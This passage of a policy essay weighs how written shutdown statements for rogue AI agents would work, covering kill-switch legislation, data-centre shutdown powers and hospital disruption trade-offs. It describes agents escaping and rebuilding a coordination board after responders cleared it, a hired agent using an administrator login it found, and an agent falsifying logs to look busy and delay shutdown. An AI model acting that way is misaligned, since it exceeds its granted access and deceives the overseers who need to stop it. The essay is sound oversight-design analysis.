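| Signers | Any power comes from an agency head's separate delegation | Whether that delegation covers data centres |
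| Expiry | The statement is in force | Nothing |

The trigger is hard to apply here because the developer reports a rogue agent, while the firm that runs the agent sends logs showing normal work. One officer might take this for a dispute between two companies and wait until morning. Another might notice that the logs come from the system under suspicion and phone one of the hacked organisations to ask what it can see. That call is probably the most useful thing either officer could do in the first ten minutes.

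An American officer would then have almost no legal power to use. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. Even cutting the grid connection might not work, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost theirs. So the officer has to persuade the data centre's operator, which is why the draft includes the words "otherwise ask".

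The narrowest step is for the operator to disconnect only the machines the firm rents. If that works, the hospitals lose nothing and the officer doesn't have to choose. The case is hard when the agent has spread to other customers' machines and the operator can't tell which ones.

Officers could then disagree about whether leaving the site on would "clearly endanger more people". A cautious officer would weigh the patients of three hospitals, who would certainly lose their blood tests, against victims whom nobody has yet identified. That officer could point to June 2024, when criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. The attack delayed 11,000 appointments and forced hospitals to suspend blood transfusions, according to a speaker in the parliamentary debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information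 Systems) Bill*. A bolder officer would answer that the agent is already inside other hospitals and could cause the same disruption at many more.

If "until they have moved to a backup" were changed to "until they have had an hour to move to a backup", the cautious officer would ask for the shutdown at 5 a.m. instead of 10 a.m. If the agent breaks into ten organisations an hour, the change spares 50 of them but leaves three hospitals without their normal systems for five hours. Whether the change does more good than harm depends on what those hospitals are doing that morning, so the officer should ring them before the hour is up. A better phrase might be "an hour, or longer if a hospital tells you that patients would die".

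The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the government more power in cases like this one by letting the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup. But the bill as introduced mainly covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. The order might therefore go to the developer, which is already asking for help, and not to the firm or the data centre. Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when its sponsor was pressing for a vote before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A rival Senate bill would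 leave control of the kill switch with the companies, Stan reports.

A British proposal addresses the officer's problem more directly. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the government give a minister power to shut down data centres when an AI-related breach poses a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption to essential services, which shutting down this building might also cause. The amendment would require secure communication channels, regular exercises and a review before a site reopens, but it has no step for moving hospitals to a backup first, so a minister who used the power would also need something like the draft's last limit. In both countries the power would belong to a senior politician, so a duty officer would still need a written delegation to use it.

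### When the statement makes things worse

Staff can follow sensible priorities and still work on the wrong problem. On July 5, for example, OpenAI's responders repaired the service that the agents had taken over, without seeing why the agents' message board mattered. The repair happened to clear the board, but the agents had a new one by July 8. If the responders had been following a statement that ranked "secure our systems, then restore service", they could have marked both items complete and been more confident that they had finished.

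The developer's draft could do more direct harm. Suppose a hospital uses the developer's agent to move its pharmacy records to a new database overnight. Partway through, the agent hits an error and continues by using an administrator's login it found in a file. A monitor flags an agent using a stolen login on a hospital's servers. The engineers read the trigger, conclude that patients may be in danger and pause the agent within a minute.

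The old database is now locked and the new one is half full, so nurses can't look up doses for nine hours. If the agent had worked for four more minutes, the hospital would have had complete records and one misused login to investigate. The limit on shutting off a model that hospitals use did not stop the engineers, because they had paused only one job and thought it was endangering people. Without a statement, they would probably have hesitated and called the hospital, where someone could have told them to let the agent finish.

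Better wording might have helped. The U.S. Army expects subordinates who depart from a plan to consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. The equivalent here would be "Pause the job at once, unless it is halfway through a change that people depend on." But the alert covered only the login, so the engineers did not know that the agent was moving records. The developer would also have to include the agent's current task in the alert.

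That exception could also do harm in a real attack. Engineers would spend several minutes checking whether it was safe to stop, and an agent that falsified its logs could appear to be in the middle of important work for hours. If interrupting useful work does 20 times as much harm as a four-minute delay in stopping a real attack, pausing first is the better policy as long as fewer than one in 21 such alerts come from useful work.

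A developer could estimate that share from its past alerts. It is probably close to zero for agents that have escaped from a test, since nobody outside asked for their work, but it could easily be above one in 21 for agents that customers have hired. The developer could keep "pause at once" for tests and training runs, and add a different instruction for hired agents: "Ring the customer while you page us, and pause after four minutes if nobody there can tell you what the agent is doing." Under that instruction, the pharmacy records would have been complete before anyone stopped the agent. However, the drafters would have had to foresee a hired agent with a stolen login, and they are more likely to think of that case after a rehearsal or an accident.
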